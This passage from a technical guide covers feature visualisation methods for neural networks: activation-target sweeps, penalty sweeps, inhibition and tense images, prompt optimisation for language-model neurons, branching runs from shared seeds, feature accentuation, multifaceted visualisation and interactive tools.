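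Around ten targets is a reasonable first pass. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) used eleven, ranging from below the responses to natural images to above them. After that, extra runs are most useful where the content changes. If the image shows plates at 3 and wheels at 4, a run at 3.5 halves the interval containing the change, and another at 3.25 or 3.75 halves it again. Further halving is not useful once the steps are smaller than the scatter between restarts.

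The sweep should include the seed's own activation as a target. In the linear case, optimising for this target returns the seed unchanged. In practice, the regulariser often alters the image anyway, and the researcher can then discount the same changes in the rest of the sweep.

Negative targets only make sense before ReLU. Wherever ReLU outputs zero, its gradient is also zero, so a run that starts from an image with no activation has no gradient to follow. Whether images with negative activations mean anything depends on the unit. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) simulated two classic types of visual neuron on 200,000 images. The images that least activated the "simple" cell, which responds to stripes in one exact position, were coherent and showed stripes at the same angle but shifted. The "complex"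 cell, which tolerates shifts, had no coherent least-activating images. Many real neurons in area V4 of the monkey brain resembled the simple cell in that particular contours, colours or textures consistently suppressed them.

Activity may be harder to lower than to raise. In preliminary work, Gaziv and colleagues found that their image changes typically lowered activity by less than they could raise it, so they concentrated on increases. A sweep can therefore be lopsided around the seed without being faulty.

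Targets beyond the natural range exaggerate whatever the unit responds to, which makes it easier to see. They also help check whether the ordinary maximal image is a fair guide to the unit's everyday behaviour. It probably is if the image at a target of 12 is a bolder version of the image at 5. If new content appears only at targets above 6, which the channel never reaches on photographs, the maximal image is misleading.

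### Fresh starts and chained starts

The runs in a sweep can all start from the same seed, or each can start from the result of the one before. Chained runs usually give a smoother series and need fewer steps, since the image for a target of 5 is already close to one for 6. They also tend to keep details from earlier images. If the run at 2 puts a plate in the top left corner, the run at 3 is likely to build on that plate, even if the unit would respond just as well to something else.

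Chaining can change only the starting point of each run, or it can also change the penalty so that it measures distance from the previous image instead of the original seed. In the linear case, changing only the starting point gives the same results as before, because the loss has a single minimum and every start leads to it. In a real network there are many minima, so the start matters. Changing the penalty as well alters the attained activations even in the linear case. The run at 6 still attains 5, but the run at 11 now covers four fifths of the distance from 5 and attains 9.8 instead of 9. This narrows the gap between the requested and attained activations, but the images can drift far from the original seed because the penalty no longer keeps them near it.

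Running the chain in both directions is a simple test for inherited content. Suppose the upward chain shows plates at a target of 3 and wheels at 6, and the downward chain, starting from the wheels at 6, shows faint wheels at 3. Both images meet the target of 3, so the plates depend on the chain's direction as well as on the unit. Starting each run independently avoids this problem, but the images change less smoothly from one target to the next. Independent runs are better for evidence, and chains are useful for illustrating a change that independent runs have already confirmed.

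### Plateaus, jumps and changes of contrast

On a plateau, the attained activation stops rising while the requested activation continues to increase. Sometimes the unit has reached its maximum, but more often the optimisation procedure is limiting it. Pixels have a maximum brightness, the penalty may grow too fast, or the run may be stuck at a local peak. The researcher can check by lowering λ, taking more steps and trying other seeds. If the curve then rises, the procedure caused the plateau. A flat stretch at exactly zero usually means that the researcher recorded the activation after ReLU.

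Jumps are harder to interpret because they can reflect either a real change in what the unit responds to or an accident of the optimisation. A unit that responds to plates when moderately active and to wheels when highly active should produce a sudden change of content, but two neighbouring runs can also land on different peaks by chance. A real switch should appear at about the same attained activation in most restarts, from several seeds and in both directions of a chain. If the jump occurs at varying activations, both kinds of image are probably available over a wide range of activations.

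The third warning sign is a series in which only the contrast changes. This is the correct result for a linear unit, but for other units it can be a shortcut. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added at each layer), doubling every pixel value doubles every activation, so a run can turn an image with an activation of 6 into one with an activation of 12 by raising the contrast. Real networks have bias terms, but the shortcut often works approximately. To check for it, the researcher can raise the contrast of the image for 6 until the activation reaches 12, then compare the result with the optimised image for 12. If they look alike, the second run has shown nothing new about the unit beyond the effect of contrast.

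Giving every image the same overall magnitude closes off the shortcut. *Letting the neural code speak* does this when it ranks 1.2 million photographs for each neuron. The photographs all have equal magnitude within the part of the scene that the neuron responds to, so differences in response reflect content and not contrast. MACO has a similar effect because it fixes the strength of every wave. The drawback is that fixing the magnitude puts a new limit on the response. A linear unit with |w| = 2 cannot exceed 6 on images of magnitude 3, whatever they show, and the plot will have a plateau at 6 that gives no information about the unit's preferences.

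### Sweeping a mix of units or directions

The target need not be a level. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert swept the balance between two channels, which amounts to maximising

(1 − α)a₁(x) + αa₂(x)

for a series of values of α from 0 to 1. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* shows six images from such a series, which runs from a neuron that seems to detect artistic patterns to one that seems to detect lizard eyes. The swirls gradually turn into eyeballs.

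Separate runs would have put the swirls and the eyes in different places. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert aligned them by adding a small term that favours similar lower-layer activations in neighbouring images. They also built each image from two sets of numbers, one shared across the series and one specific to that image. Starting every run from the same seed is another way to keep images aligned. These measures make the series much easier to read, but they also make it smoother, so a gradual transition is weak evidence that the network itself blends the two features gradually.

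The weight α also doesn't measure how active each unit is. Suppose the wheel channel can reach 60 and a fur channel only 6. At α = 0.5, an image of nothing but wheels scores 30 and an image of nothing but fur scores 3, so the "halfway" image will be nearly all wheels. Dividing each activation by the unit's natural spread helps. A stricter version sets target activations t₁ and t₂ for the two units and minimises (a₁ − t₁)² + (a₂ − t₂)². This gives a curve of attained activation to inspect for each unit.

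In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) combined learned directions instead of channels. The network was a small version of DINOv3, which turns any image into a list of 384 numbers called an embedding. Jensen trained a sparse autoencoder that found about 12,000 directions in this space, then optimised images to match them. Adding the direction for corn kernels to the direction for a triumphal arch produced an image of an arch made of corn kernels.

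Jensen's objective was cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the image's embedding e with the target direction d and ignores their lengths:

cos(e, d) = e·d / (|e||d|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the embedding and the chosen direction point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Making the embedding longer doesn't change the score, which removes part of the contrast shortcut. But a sweep over cosine similarity therefore varies how purely the embedding points in the chosen direction, not how strong the response is. Mixing directions lowers the score, so an embedding exactly halfway between two perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 0.71 to each. A sweep from corn to arch should therefore report both similarities along the way.

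To keep noise out, Jensen generated the pixels through an untrained network, penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, and cropped and altered the image at each step as DINOv3's developers did during training. Jensen also used the procedure to reproduce three photographs from their embeddings, four times each. The results captured the general scene, such as mountains, snow and a lake, but varied from run to run. They also had more saturated colours and higher contrast than the photographs, and misplaced or duplicated objects. Jensen attributes much of this to the image generation. Anything that appears at every target in a sweep, such as garish colour, may also come from the image generation.

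### Sweeping the penalty

Holding t fixed and varying λ shows how much of an image depends on the regulariser. In the linear example with a target of 6, the attained value is 5.9 when λ is 0.1, 3.5 when λ is 4 and 1.5 when λ is 36. The useful values of λ span a wide range, so it is better to multiply λ by a constant factor at each step than to add a fixed amount.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method for exaggerating what a unit responds to in a photograph. It reports that without a constraint, unnatural shapes appear all over the image, and that with too tight a constraint, the image does not visibly change, as with adversarial examples. The linear case is a poor guide here, because in a deep network an invisible change may be enough to reach the target. All the dots in the plot of attained activation can then lie on the diagonal while every image looks like the seed, so the plot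 shows which runs missed their targets but not which runs reached them without a visible change.

### Excitation against inhibition

Different kinds of picture can meet a target of zero. A blank wall may leave the wheel channel at zero because nothing in the picture affects it. A picture of a round clock may also leave it at zero, because the round outline excites the channel and the numerals suppress it by the same amount. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies pictures of the second kind, which excite and inhibit a unit at the same time.

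They argue that these pictures explain inhibition better than the most negative ones do. ReLU turns both −2 and −10 into zero, so there is no benefit in pushing a unit further down. Negative weights are useful because they cancel excitation that would activate the unit by mistake, as when a duck's bill resembles a banana. Very negative images are also hard to interpret. In the first layer of Inception V1, they are roughly the most exciting images with the colours reversed, and people could learn to predict one kind from the other, but they could not do this in later layers.

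Hamblin and colleagues find tense images by splitting a unit's activation into contributions from neurons in an earlier layer. Each contribution is the earlier neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the unit with respect to that neuron. E⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions, E⁻ is the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones, and the unit's activation is approximately E⁺ − E⁻. For example, if two earlier neurons contribute, one with activation 3 and gradient 2 and the other with activation 4 and gradient −1.5, then E⁺ and E⁻ are both 6 and the unit's activation is approximately zero.

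The split is exact only for a linear network, so it was tested on 20 random output scores in several networks. The total contribution correlated almost perfectly with the score when measured at most layers, but poorly when measured at the pixels. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, also weakened the correlation.

They then took the photographs whose activation was within half a standard deviation below zero and kept the ten with the largest total of positive and negative contributions. From each photograph they optimised two images, one towards its positive contributions and the other towards its negative ones. For a curve detector in Inception V1, some tense photographs contained a curve that excited the detector and, elsewhere, a curve bent the opposite way that inhibited it. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, which made these photographs much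 harder to understand from a heat map alone.

This suggests a sweep that holds the activation at zero and raises E⁺ + E⁻ from one run to the next. The early images would show things that are irrelevant to the unit, and the later ones would show things that excite it strongly but also inhibit it enough to cancel the excitation. Superposition is a serious obstacle because an unrelated feature can excite the unit through interference, which negative weights may then cancel. Hamblin and colleagues warn that an image of such a feature would have large E⁺ and E⁻ even though it is irrelevant to what the unit detects.

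### Sweeps in text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is no way to make a token slightly more like another one. The computer has to swap whole tokens instead. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, introduced a method for this called evolutionary prompt optimisation, or EPO. It looks for a prompt that scores highly on

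activation − λ · (average cross-entropy)

Cross-entropy measures how surprising each token is to a language model, given the tokens before it. Low values mean fluent text. Without this term the result is usually gibberish, but the right λ differs from unit to unit, so EPO tries a range of them at once:

1. The computer starts with eight random prompts, each 12 tokens long, and eight values of λ from 0.1 to 10.
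2. For each prompt, it uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would help most, and keeps the best 512 for each position.
3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping a single token.
4. It measures the actual activation and cross-entropy of all 256 variants and keeps the best one for each λ.

It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one of the prompts and rebuilds the set, because the search often gets stuck.

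The sweep produces a series of prompts with different trade-offs between activation and fluency. For one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, the most fluent prompt had a cross-entropy of 3.7 and an activation of about zero. Another prompt had a cross-entropy of 4.4 and an activation of 2.6, and the most extreme had a cross-entropy of 12 and an activation of 6.7. Ordinary 12-token passages have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and Thompson and colleagues treat values below 6 as within the normal range.

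They studied another neuron more closely, with 60 runs from different random prompts. Each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. A single run could therefore have missed nearly everything of interest, and even a smooth-looking series from one run is a poor guide to what the neuron can do.

Above an activation of 5, the neuron responded almost only to phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple". At activations up to 5, it responded to many other kinds of prompt. Someone who looked only at the highest activations would have called it an "example" neuron and missed these other prompts. The search also found combinations like "ie example, if", which activated the neuron strongly and would be very hard to find in a dataset. A neuron in an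 earlier layer showed no such threshold. Even at its highest activations, it responded to a mixture of list numbers, words for components and the word "depending".

EPO sweeps the penalty rather than the activation level, so the activations it returns are unevenly spaced. A researcher who wants a prompt with an activation of exactly 4 could replace the activation *a* in the score with −(a − 4)². The match would still be approximate, because each token swap changes the activation in a discrete step.

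Later work applied EPO to the entries of sparse autoencoders. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) assembled 205 of these entries from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. The entries differed in how often they are active, how varied the words that activate them are, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. The researchers mainly criticised EPO for changing one token at a time, because reaching a prompt that is both fluent and highly activating may require several simultaneous changes, none of which helps on its own. They tried two remedies. In one, a language model periodically rewrites the prompts, and in the other, a second model fills in the text around the most important tokens. Both gave better compromises between activation and fluency than plain EPO.

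Graham and colleagues also checked whether cross-entropy is a sensible measure of fluency. On a sample of prompts, it agreed closely with human ratings (a correlation of 0.94), but prompts with very low values often repeated one word. They kept only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. A sweep over λ should have a similar floor, because otherwise the prompts at its most "fluent" end may just be repetition.

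In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found that the starting prompt strongly affected whether a search succeeded. Prompts optimised side by side for the same entry often ended with very different scores. Their method, ADAPT, therefore first builds promising starting prompts from likely next tokens, then improves them in three groups that do not compete with each other, so that one early success cannot crowd out the alternatives. On entries from Gemma 2 2B, it consistently outperformed EPO across layers and types of entry.

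EPO returns eight compromises from one run, which took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor. ADAPT uses one maximum penalty per run, so a comparable series needs eight runs of about 80 seconds each, or roughly 11 minutes. The separate groups make it easier to see whether an entry responds to more than one kind of text.

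## Branching runs from a common starting image

Suppose a researcher wants to compare the wheel channel with a channel that detects clocks. If each run starts from its own noise, the wheel run may end with a large wheel at the top left and the clock run with a small, tilted dial near the bottom. One unit may really respond to spokes and the other to numerals, but the differences in position, size and tilt come from the noise. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), an article on how to represent an image while optimising it, notes that the layout changes even between runs with the same objective. These changes can hide the effect of a slightly different objective.

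The linear unit from the previous section gives an idea of the scale. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. If two seeds contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the distance between them is about

0.1 × √(2 × 12,288) ≈ 15.7

The run with a target of 6 added the pattern w, which has a length of 2, to its seed. Two such units with unrelated patterns therefore give images about 2.8 apart if they share a seed and about 16 apart if they don't. Subtracting one image from the other removes a shared seed and leaves only the two edits. In a deep network the seed does not cancel fully, because it also affects which edit the optimisation finds. But the difference between two images is still much easier to attribute to the targets when the seed is shared.

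### The branching procedure

Branches should have everything in common except the target:

1. Choose a seed and record how strongly it activates each unit in the comparison.
2. Save the starting state, which consists of the image in the form that the computer optimises (such as Fourier values) and the optimiser's internal numbers.
3. Draw the random shifts, crops and noise for every step in advance, and save them as a list.
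4. For each target, load the saved state and run the same number of steps with the same list and settings. Include one branch whose target is the seed's own activation.
5. Restart every branch with a new list. Within each round of restarts, all branches use the same list.
6. Repeat everything from several other seeds.

With four targets, five restarts and six seeds, this takes 120 runs, or 96 minutes at 48 seconds per run.

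When branches start from the middle of an earlier run, the optimiser's state affects them. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, and with its usual settings a tenth of the old average fades at each step. After ten steps 35% of it is left, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. A branch from a wheel run therefore keeps moving towards wheels for a while, whatever its new target. Setting the averages to zero avoids this, but keeping them is also acceptable as long as all the branches do the same.

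The branches share a fixed list of shifts and crops because they may develop detail in different places if one uses a crop of the left half of the image at a step where another uses the right half. Saving only the random seed is not always enough, because a branch that draws one extra random number will get different crops from then on. With a fixed list, however, the image may suit those particular crops. The restarts check for that and also measure the drift from rounding that Bladon and Bent reported.

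### Noise, photographs and saved midpoints

Fixed noise contains no objects, so anything recognisable in the result comes from the target or the regulariser. This makes noise a natural seed for finding what a unit responds to in general. Using several noise seeds can also show which variations a unit tolerates. *Beyond Pixels* (2025), which presents a method for finding three-dimensional shapes that excite visual neurons, tried this on a simulated complex cell. Different seeds produced stripes in different positions, as expected for a cell that tolerates shifts. Noise is less useful for finding unrelated preferences, because runs from different noise often converge on similar images.

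Starting from a photograph suits narrower questions, such as what in the picture excites the unit or what would have to change for the unit to respond. The run also starts from an image that resembles the network's ordinary input, though later images may not. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that such a run easily ends in an adversarial example, with almost no visible change to the photograph. The photograph can also change too much. According to *Feature Accentuation*, a learning rate that works for noise may change a photograph so much in the first few steps that the run never gets back to it.

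A saved midpoint is an image from partway through an earlier run, say step 128 of 512. By then the large shapes are in place, so branches from it tend to line up closely. This helps with targets that are nearly the same, such as a wheel channel in one layer and a similar one in the next. Comparing branches from different midpoints can also show when a run's content becomes fixed. If changing the target from a wheel to a clock at step 64 gives a clock, but the same change at step 256 leaves a wheel with a few numerals, the content became fixed somewhere between those steps.

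As with chained runs, the drawback is that a branch can keep content from its starting image. A clock branch that starts from a half-finished wheel may keep the rim even if rims barely activate the clock channel. To check for this, the researcher can also start both branches from a half-finished clock and discount any feature that appears with only one of the two starting images.

### Feature accentuation

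A photograph is only useful as a seed if the result still resembles it, and this is the problem that *Feature Accentuation*, by Hamblin, Fel and colleagues, addresses. The method optimises the Fourier values z of an image, starting from those of the photograph x₀:

z* = argmax over z of [ a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖ ], where x = F⁻¹(z)

Here h is the list of activations in an early layer of the network, and τ is a random crop with a little added noise. The first term raises the unit's activation, and the second keeps the early layer's activations for the edited image close to those for the photograph.

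The starting photograph and its edited version go through the same crop, so the penalty is zero before any edits. With different crops, even an unedited photograph would differ from itself in the early layer, and the penalty would mostly measure the mismatch between the crops. Each step averages the score over 16 crops of many sizes. Small crops sharpen the result, but using only small crops fills the image with tiny hallucinated objects.

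Penalising the distance between pixels would be simpler, but the run would then spread faint patterns over the whole picture, including the background, because pixel distance understates how different such patterns look. Take three grey images of n pixels each: one with every pixel at 0.4, one with every pixel at 0.6, and one with stripes of 0.4 and 0.6. The two plain images are 0.2√n apart, but the striped image is only about 0.14√n from each, because it differs from either in only half its pixels. To a person, the striped image is the odd one out. An early layer contains edge detectors that respond to these patterns, so a penalty based on that layer penalises them more heavily. A late layer is a poor choice because it discards so much detail that the picture can become badly distorted without much penalty. The paper mostly uses mixed3a, a fairly early layer of Inception V1.

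The right λ depends on the network. To find it, one can measure the distance between the result and the photograph in the chosen layer at extreme values of λ (the paper uses 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶), then look for a λ that gives an intermediate distance. Across 50 photographs, the useful range was similar within each of two networks but differed between them. One search per network and layer is therefore usually enough, and all branches can use the same value.

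The paper also reports runs of MACO that used the wave strengths of the seed photograph instead of the ImageNet average. The results were slightly noisier and had less contrast than those of the ordinary Fourier method, probably because the constraint was too tight for a run that already had to stay near a photograph.

A picture of an iguana raises several of Inception V1's category scores at once, and accentuating each score in a separate branch from that picture makes different parts of the animal more pronounced. The method can also explain mistakes. The network had labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and accentuating "truck" turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In another case, orange-tipped arrows in an archery scene became the handle of a chainsaw.

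But a visible change doesn't prove that the photograph contained the feature. When the target was "school bus", one of the categories that the iguana inhibited most, the image changed a great deal, although nothing in it had looked like a bus to the network. A photograph that is already an excellent example of the target may hardly change at all. The paper therefore recommends hiding the parts of the result that had little influence on the unit in the original photograph. Any method that scores the influence u of each region will do, but the cut-offs must come from many photographs:

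opacity = (u − P₁)/(P₂ − P₁), limited to the range from 0 to 1

P₁ and P₂ are chosen percentiles of the influence scores across the whole collection. If P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 6, a region with a score of 3 is 25% visible. If no region in a photograph of an iguana scores above 2 for "school bus", none of the photograph is visible, whereas cut-offs based on that photograph alone would always reveal something.

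The main experiment tested whether the network processes accentuated images the same way it processes photographs. Each of 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet categories was accentuated towards its own category, and activations were compared throughout Inception V1. In most layers, ordinary feature visualisations correlated poorly with photographs of the same category. Accentuated images correlated with those photographs better than the photographs did with one another, with each image's own seed photograph excluded, and moderate values of λ worked best.

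This is good evidence that starting from a photograph and penalising departures from it can keep the network in a familiar state. But each photograph already belonged to the target category, so the result may not carry over to a branch that pushes a photograph of an iguana towards the bus category. Closeness to the category is also different from closeness to the starting photograph. The paper notes that accentuated images tend to activate the network in ways typical of other photographs in the category.

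A second experiment tested whether people learn anything from the images. For each of 50 units in a later layer, the experiment used an unusual photograph that strongly excited the unit but that the network represented very differently from the unit's top dataset example. Participants saw that top example, an accentuated version of the unusual photograph, or no explanation. They then chose which of two new images, both similar to the unusual photograph, excited the unit.

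| Explanation | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| Top dataset example | 55.9% |
| Accentuated photograph | 58.4% |

Almost 100 people took part in each condition. The paper reports that accentuation did significantly better (p = 0.021), but it beat the dataset example by 2.5 points, and the listed standard errors are about 5 points. Even with the best explanation, people were wrong about four times in ten.

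### Later work that edits one photograph

The published loss maximises activation. Replacing its first term with the target-level loss turns accentuation into a sweep that starts from a photograph. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, combined such sweeps with branches. They used two models that predicted the firing of the same neurons in a monkey's visual cortex about equally well, one of them built on a network trained to resist adversarial examples. For each model, they made eleven images from each of ten photographs, aimed at different levels of firing. Because both models' images started from the same photographs, comparing them could reveal what each model relied on. The robust model's edits seemed to emphasise the contours of faces, and the standard model's edits concentrated on textures such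 as hair and fur.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid optimising the image altogether. They take the network's internal activations for a photograph, change the strength of one sparse autoencoder entry, and have a separate decoder network turn the result back into a picture. For each patch of the photograph, the change is

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

where h is the patch's activations, z the entry's current strength and w its direction. With z at 3, setting γ to 0 subtracts 3w, setting it to 2 adds 3w, and setting it to 1 leaves the patch alone. The edit covers only the patches that account for 80% of the entry's total activation. In one comparison, two entries were active on nearly the same parts of the same bird photographs. The edits suggested that one represented whether a pattern was present and the other how dense it was.

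To measure whether such pictures help, they asked the language model GPT-5.6-Terra to predict which of two similar photographs would activate an entry more. They used 1,000 entries, with five pairs of photographs for each. For entries from DINOv3 on a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 66.3% with top dataset examples alone and 68.2% with the edited pictures as well. Adding weakly activating photographs to the top examples instead raised it to 73.0%, and all three together gave 74.8%. On ImageNet, adding the edited pictures to the top examples lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. The gain from edited pictures is modest and seems to depend on fine distinctions, and adding weakly activating photographs helps more. The method also shows something slightly different from a branch. It shows what the decoder produces when an entry changes, which may not be what would change the entry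 if it appeared in a photograph.

*Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) edits a compressed code for the starting image, rather than its pixels, to raise a unit's activation step by step. In one example, the ten photographs that activated a unit in an early layer most strongly shared no obvious pattern, but the edited images did.

### Aligning images as a group

Starting from the same seed lines up the images only at the beginning, and they can drift apart afterwards. The shared parameterisation behind the series from swirls to eyes keeps them aligned throughout. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* writes image i as follows, with Uᵢ for its own part and S for the shared one:

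Pᵢ = σ(Uᵢ + S)

σ is the logistic function, which squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. S usually has a lower resolution than the images, so it mainly carries the layout, and Uᵢ supplies the detail.

Branching works by changing the paths that the runs take. The article illustrates this with two numbers, x and y, each of which should minimise L(z) = (z² − 1)². The loss is zero at 1 and at −1, so two separate searches from random starts end with opposite signs half the time. Suppose that x starts at 0.6 and y at −0.05. The slope of L is 4z(z² − 1), which is −1.54 at x and 0.20 at y, so when each is optimised separately, x rises to 1 and y falls to −1.

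Now write x = u + s and y = v + s and optimise u, v and s together. The shared part s responds to both slopes, so y moves at a rate of

−(L′(x) + 2L′(y)) = 1.54 − 0.40 = 1.14

This is positive, so y rises with x and also ends at 1. Neither loss has changed, so −1 is still as good a solution for y. The shared part has only made it more likely that the two searches end in the same place.

Like chained runs, the shared version is better for illustration than for evidence. It suits an interpolation from swirls to eyes, but it is a disadvantage when testing whether two units differ, because each image influences the others. Adding a seventh image to a series of six can change the first six, and a clock channel may end up with a wheel's layout that it would never have produced alone. Separate branches avoid this problem because they do not affect one another after the start.

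### How one seed can hide half of what a unit detects

A unit that responds to either of two features shows the main danger of branching. Let x₁ be the amount of one feature in an image, such as wheels, and x₂ the amount of another, such as fur. The unit's activation is whichever is larger:

a(x) = max(x₁, x₂)

Suppose the target is 2 and the seed is (0.6, 0.5). Raising x₁ to 2 takes a change of 1.4 and raising x₂ takes a change of 1.5, so the smallest edit gives (2, 0.5). From the seed (0.5, 0.6), the smallest edit raises x₂ and gives (0.5, 2). The two seeds are 0.14 apart, but the results are 2.12 apart. Gradient steps lead to the same results because the gradient of a maximum is nonzero only for the larger number. A run that starts with slightly more wheel than fur therefore adds only wheel, even though adding fur would also reach the target.

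Restarts from the same seed are a poor check on a result. If each restart adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both numbers, fur overtakes wheels in about 8% of restarts from (0.6, 0.5). There is about a two in three chance that five restarts would all show wheels, which would make the result look perfectly repeatable.

The problem gets worse when the researcher compares two units. Suppose the second unit responds only to wheels, so that b(x) = x₁. From (0.6, 0.5), both branches end at (2, 0.5), so the units appear identical. From (0.5, 0.6), the branch for a ends at (0.5, 2) and the branch for b ends at (2, 0.6). The shared seed removes accidental differences in layout, but when it is (0.6, 0.5), it also hides the real difference between the units.

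Branches need several seeds. If a fraction p of the available seeds lead to a feature, the chance that n random seeds all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If half the seeds lead to it, five seeds will all miss it only 3% of the time. If a tenth do, ten seeds will all miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring the risk below 5%.

Agreement between varied seeds is more informative than agreement between restarts. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimised images for a dictionary entry in a diffusion model, which behaves differently at different stages of removing noise. At two of the three stages where the entry was most active, optimisation produced human figures from varied seeds, as also seen in the dataset examples. At the third stage the images were plain, a difference that changing the seed alone would not have revealed.

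### Choosing seeds to reveal facets

Searching for rare features with random seeds is expensive, so it makes sense to choose seeds that already lean towards different features. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, did this for a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier with eight layers. They call the different kinds of image that excite one unit its facets. Their "grocery store" unit, for example, responds both to rows of fruit and to the front of a shop. An ordinary run doesn't specify a facet, and they suspected that different parts of the image drift towards different ones. Their procedure gives each facet its own run:

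1. Collect photographs that excite the unit. For a category, this means its roughly 1,300 training photographs. For an inner unit, it means the 1,000 photographs or patches that activate it most, out of 50,000.
2. Record each photograph's activations in a high layer (4,096 numbers for a category) and compress them to 50 numbers, then to a position on a two-dimensional map where similar photographs are close together.
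3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel, and start an ordinary activation maximisation run from the blurry result.

The averaged starting image supplies a colour scheme and a rough layout, and the optimisation adds the objects. An average of 15 photographs worked better than a single photograph or an average of 50 or more. For the bow tie unit, the runs produced a tie on a white background, ties on one or two people, and cats wearing ties. Units in the two lowest layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer upwards, the facets became more varied, going from small differences in colour and rotation to quite different objects and scenes.

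Nguyen and colleagues also directly tested how the seed affects the result. They picked two photographs from different clusters of a category, blended them in a series of proportions and started a run from each blend. The results usually showed only one of the two facets. In the ostrich series, they showed either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a grassy plain. In the max(x₁, x₂) example, too, a small change in the seed can switch the run from one answer to the other.

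A run does not always stay in the facet of its seed. A run started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper produced a whole one. The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that most optimisation paths lead to them. The images are consistent with both explanations, so a missing facet is weak evidence that the unit does not respond to it. In one of the fully connected layers near the output, seeds as different as a white photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. Penalising movement away from the seed in a high layer did not help in preliminary experiments. Feature accentuation applies its penalty in an early layer, which retains more of the picture, and might work better.

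Another weakness was that the researcher had to choose the number of clusters. *DUNE* uses a clustering method that finds the number for each unit, and its examples have between one and eight clusters. One seed per cluster would be a sensible starting point for branches. Neurons in language models can have facets too. *NeuronScope* (2026) found that the pieces of text that activate one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B form several well-separated clusters.

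One can also select a facet without changing the seed. *Multimodal Neurons* trains a simple classifier called a linear probe to recognise a type of image, such as faces or text, and adds its output to the objective. The probe steers the whole run, whereas a seed acts only at the start. However, a face probe will pull the image towards a face even if the unit doesn't respond to faces, so the researcher should check the unit's own activation in the final image. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead changes the network by splitting a channel that responds to several concepts into new channels that each respond to one. Ordinary feature visualisation can then show them separately.

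## Comparing runs in an interactive tool

A script can loop through eleven targets, ten seeds and three restarts to produce 330 images of a single unit. With Lucent, a code library for feature visualisation, a researcher can load Inception V1 and render a channel in a few lines. Comparing the results takes more effort. To find out whether plates turn into wheels at the same target from every seed, the researcher has to pick the right files out of a folder and line them up, then make a different selection for the next question. An interactive tool keeps images and activations together, so the researcher can change one setting and see the new image beside the old one. But being able to look through hundreds of images in minutes also makes it easier to find one that supports a mistaken idea.

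### Four tools and their present state

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced an early example, the Deep Visualization Toolbox. It runs webcam pictures through a version of AlexNet and displays the activations of a whole layer at once. For the fifth layer, the user sees 256 small grey maps, one per channel. Selecting a channel shows nine optimised images and the nine patches of training photographs that activated it most.

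The user can test an interpretation by moving or covering things in front of the camera. The top nine patches for one channel were all human faces, but the live view showed that it also responded to a cat's face. Another channel seemed, from its top nine patches, to detect dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The optimised images partly showed the flowers, although none of the nine photographs contained any. Live activations need to be interpreted with some care, because the network's output probabilities changed noticeably with camera noise alone when no object from the training categories was in view.

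The toolbox computes only the activations live. According to its instructions, reproduced on the Ecosyste.ms page *Deep Visualization Toolbox*, the optimised images take far too much computation to generate live, so users have to compute them separately and load them as picture files. Even finding the top nine photographs for every unit took 40 hours, because it required running 1.3 million images through the network.

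OpenAI Microscope, from 2020, was a much larger collection of precomputed images. At launch it covered nine vision models with millions of images, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*. It included optimised images, dataset examples, and plots of how strongly each unit responded to artificial test patterns (Synced, 2020). OpenAI reported that Microscope cut the time needed to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds, and that this speed had been essential for discovering unexpected features. Every neuron also had its own link, so if a researcher said that one channel detected cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector, readers could open all three and judge for themselves.

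Stefan Sietzen's LucidPlayground takes the opposite approach and optimises images live in a web browser. The user changes the settings without writing code and watches the image and the activations update. In *Interactive Feature Visualization in the Browser*, Sietzen and Waldner (2019) argue that precomputed images are "always discretized samples of a continuous parameter space", so the reader can look only at settings somebody else chose. They grant that precomputed images can use more computing time and let an author direct the reader's attention.

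Youngjin Shin's playground *Feature Visualization*, which was online in June 2026, reproduces the technique from the 2017 article of the same name. It covers more than 1,500 units of Inception V1 and offers six kinds of objective, including single neurons, channels, whole layers and joint objectives.

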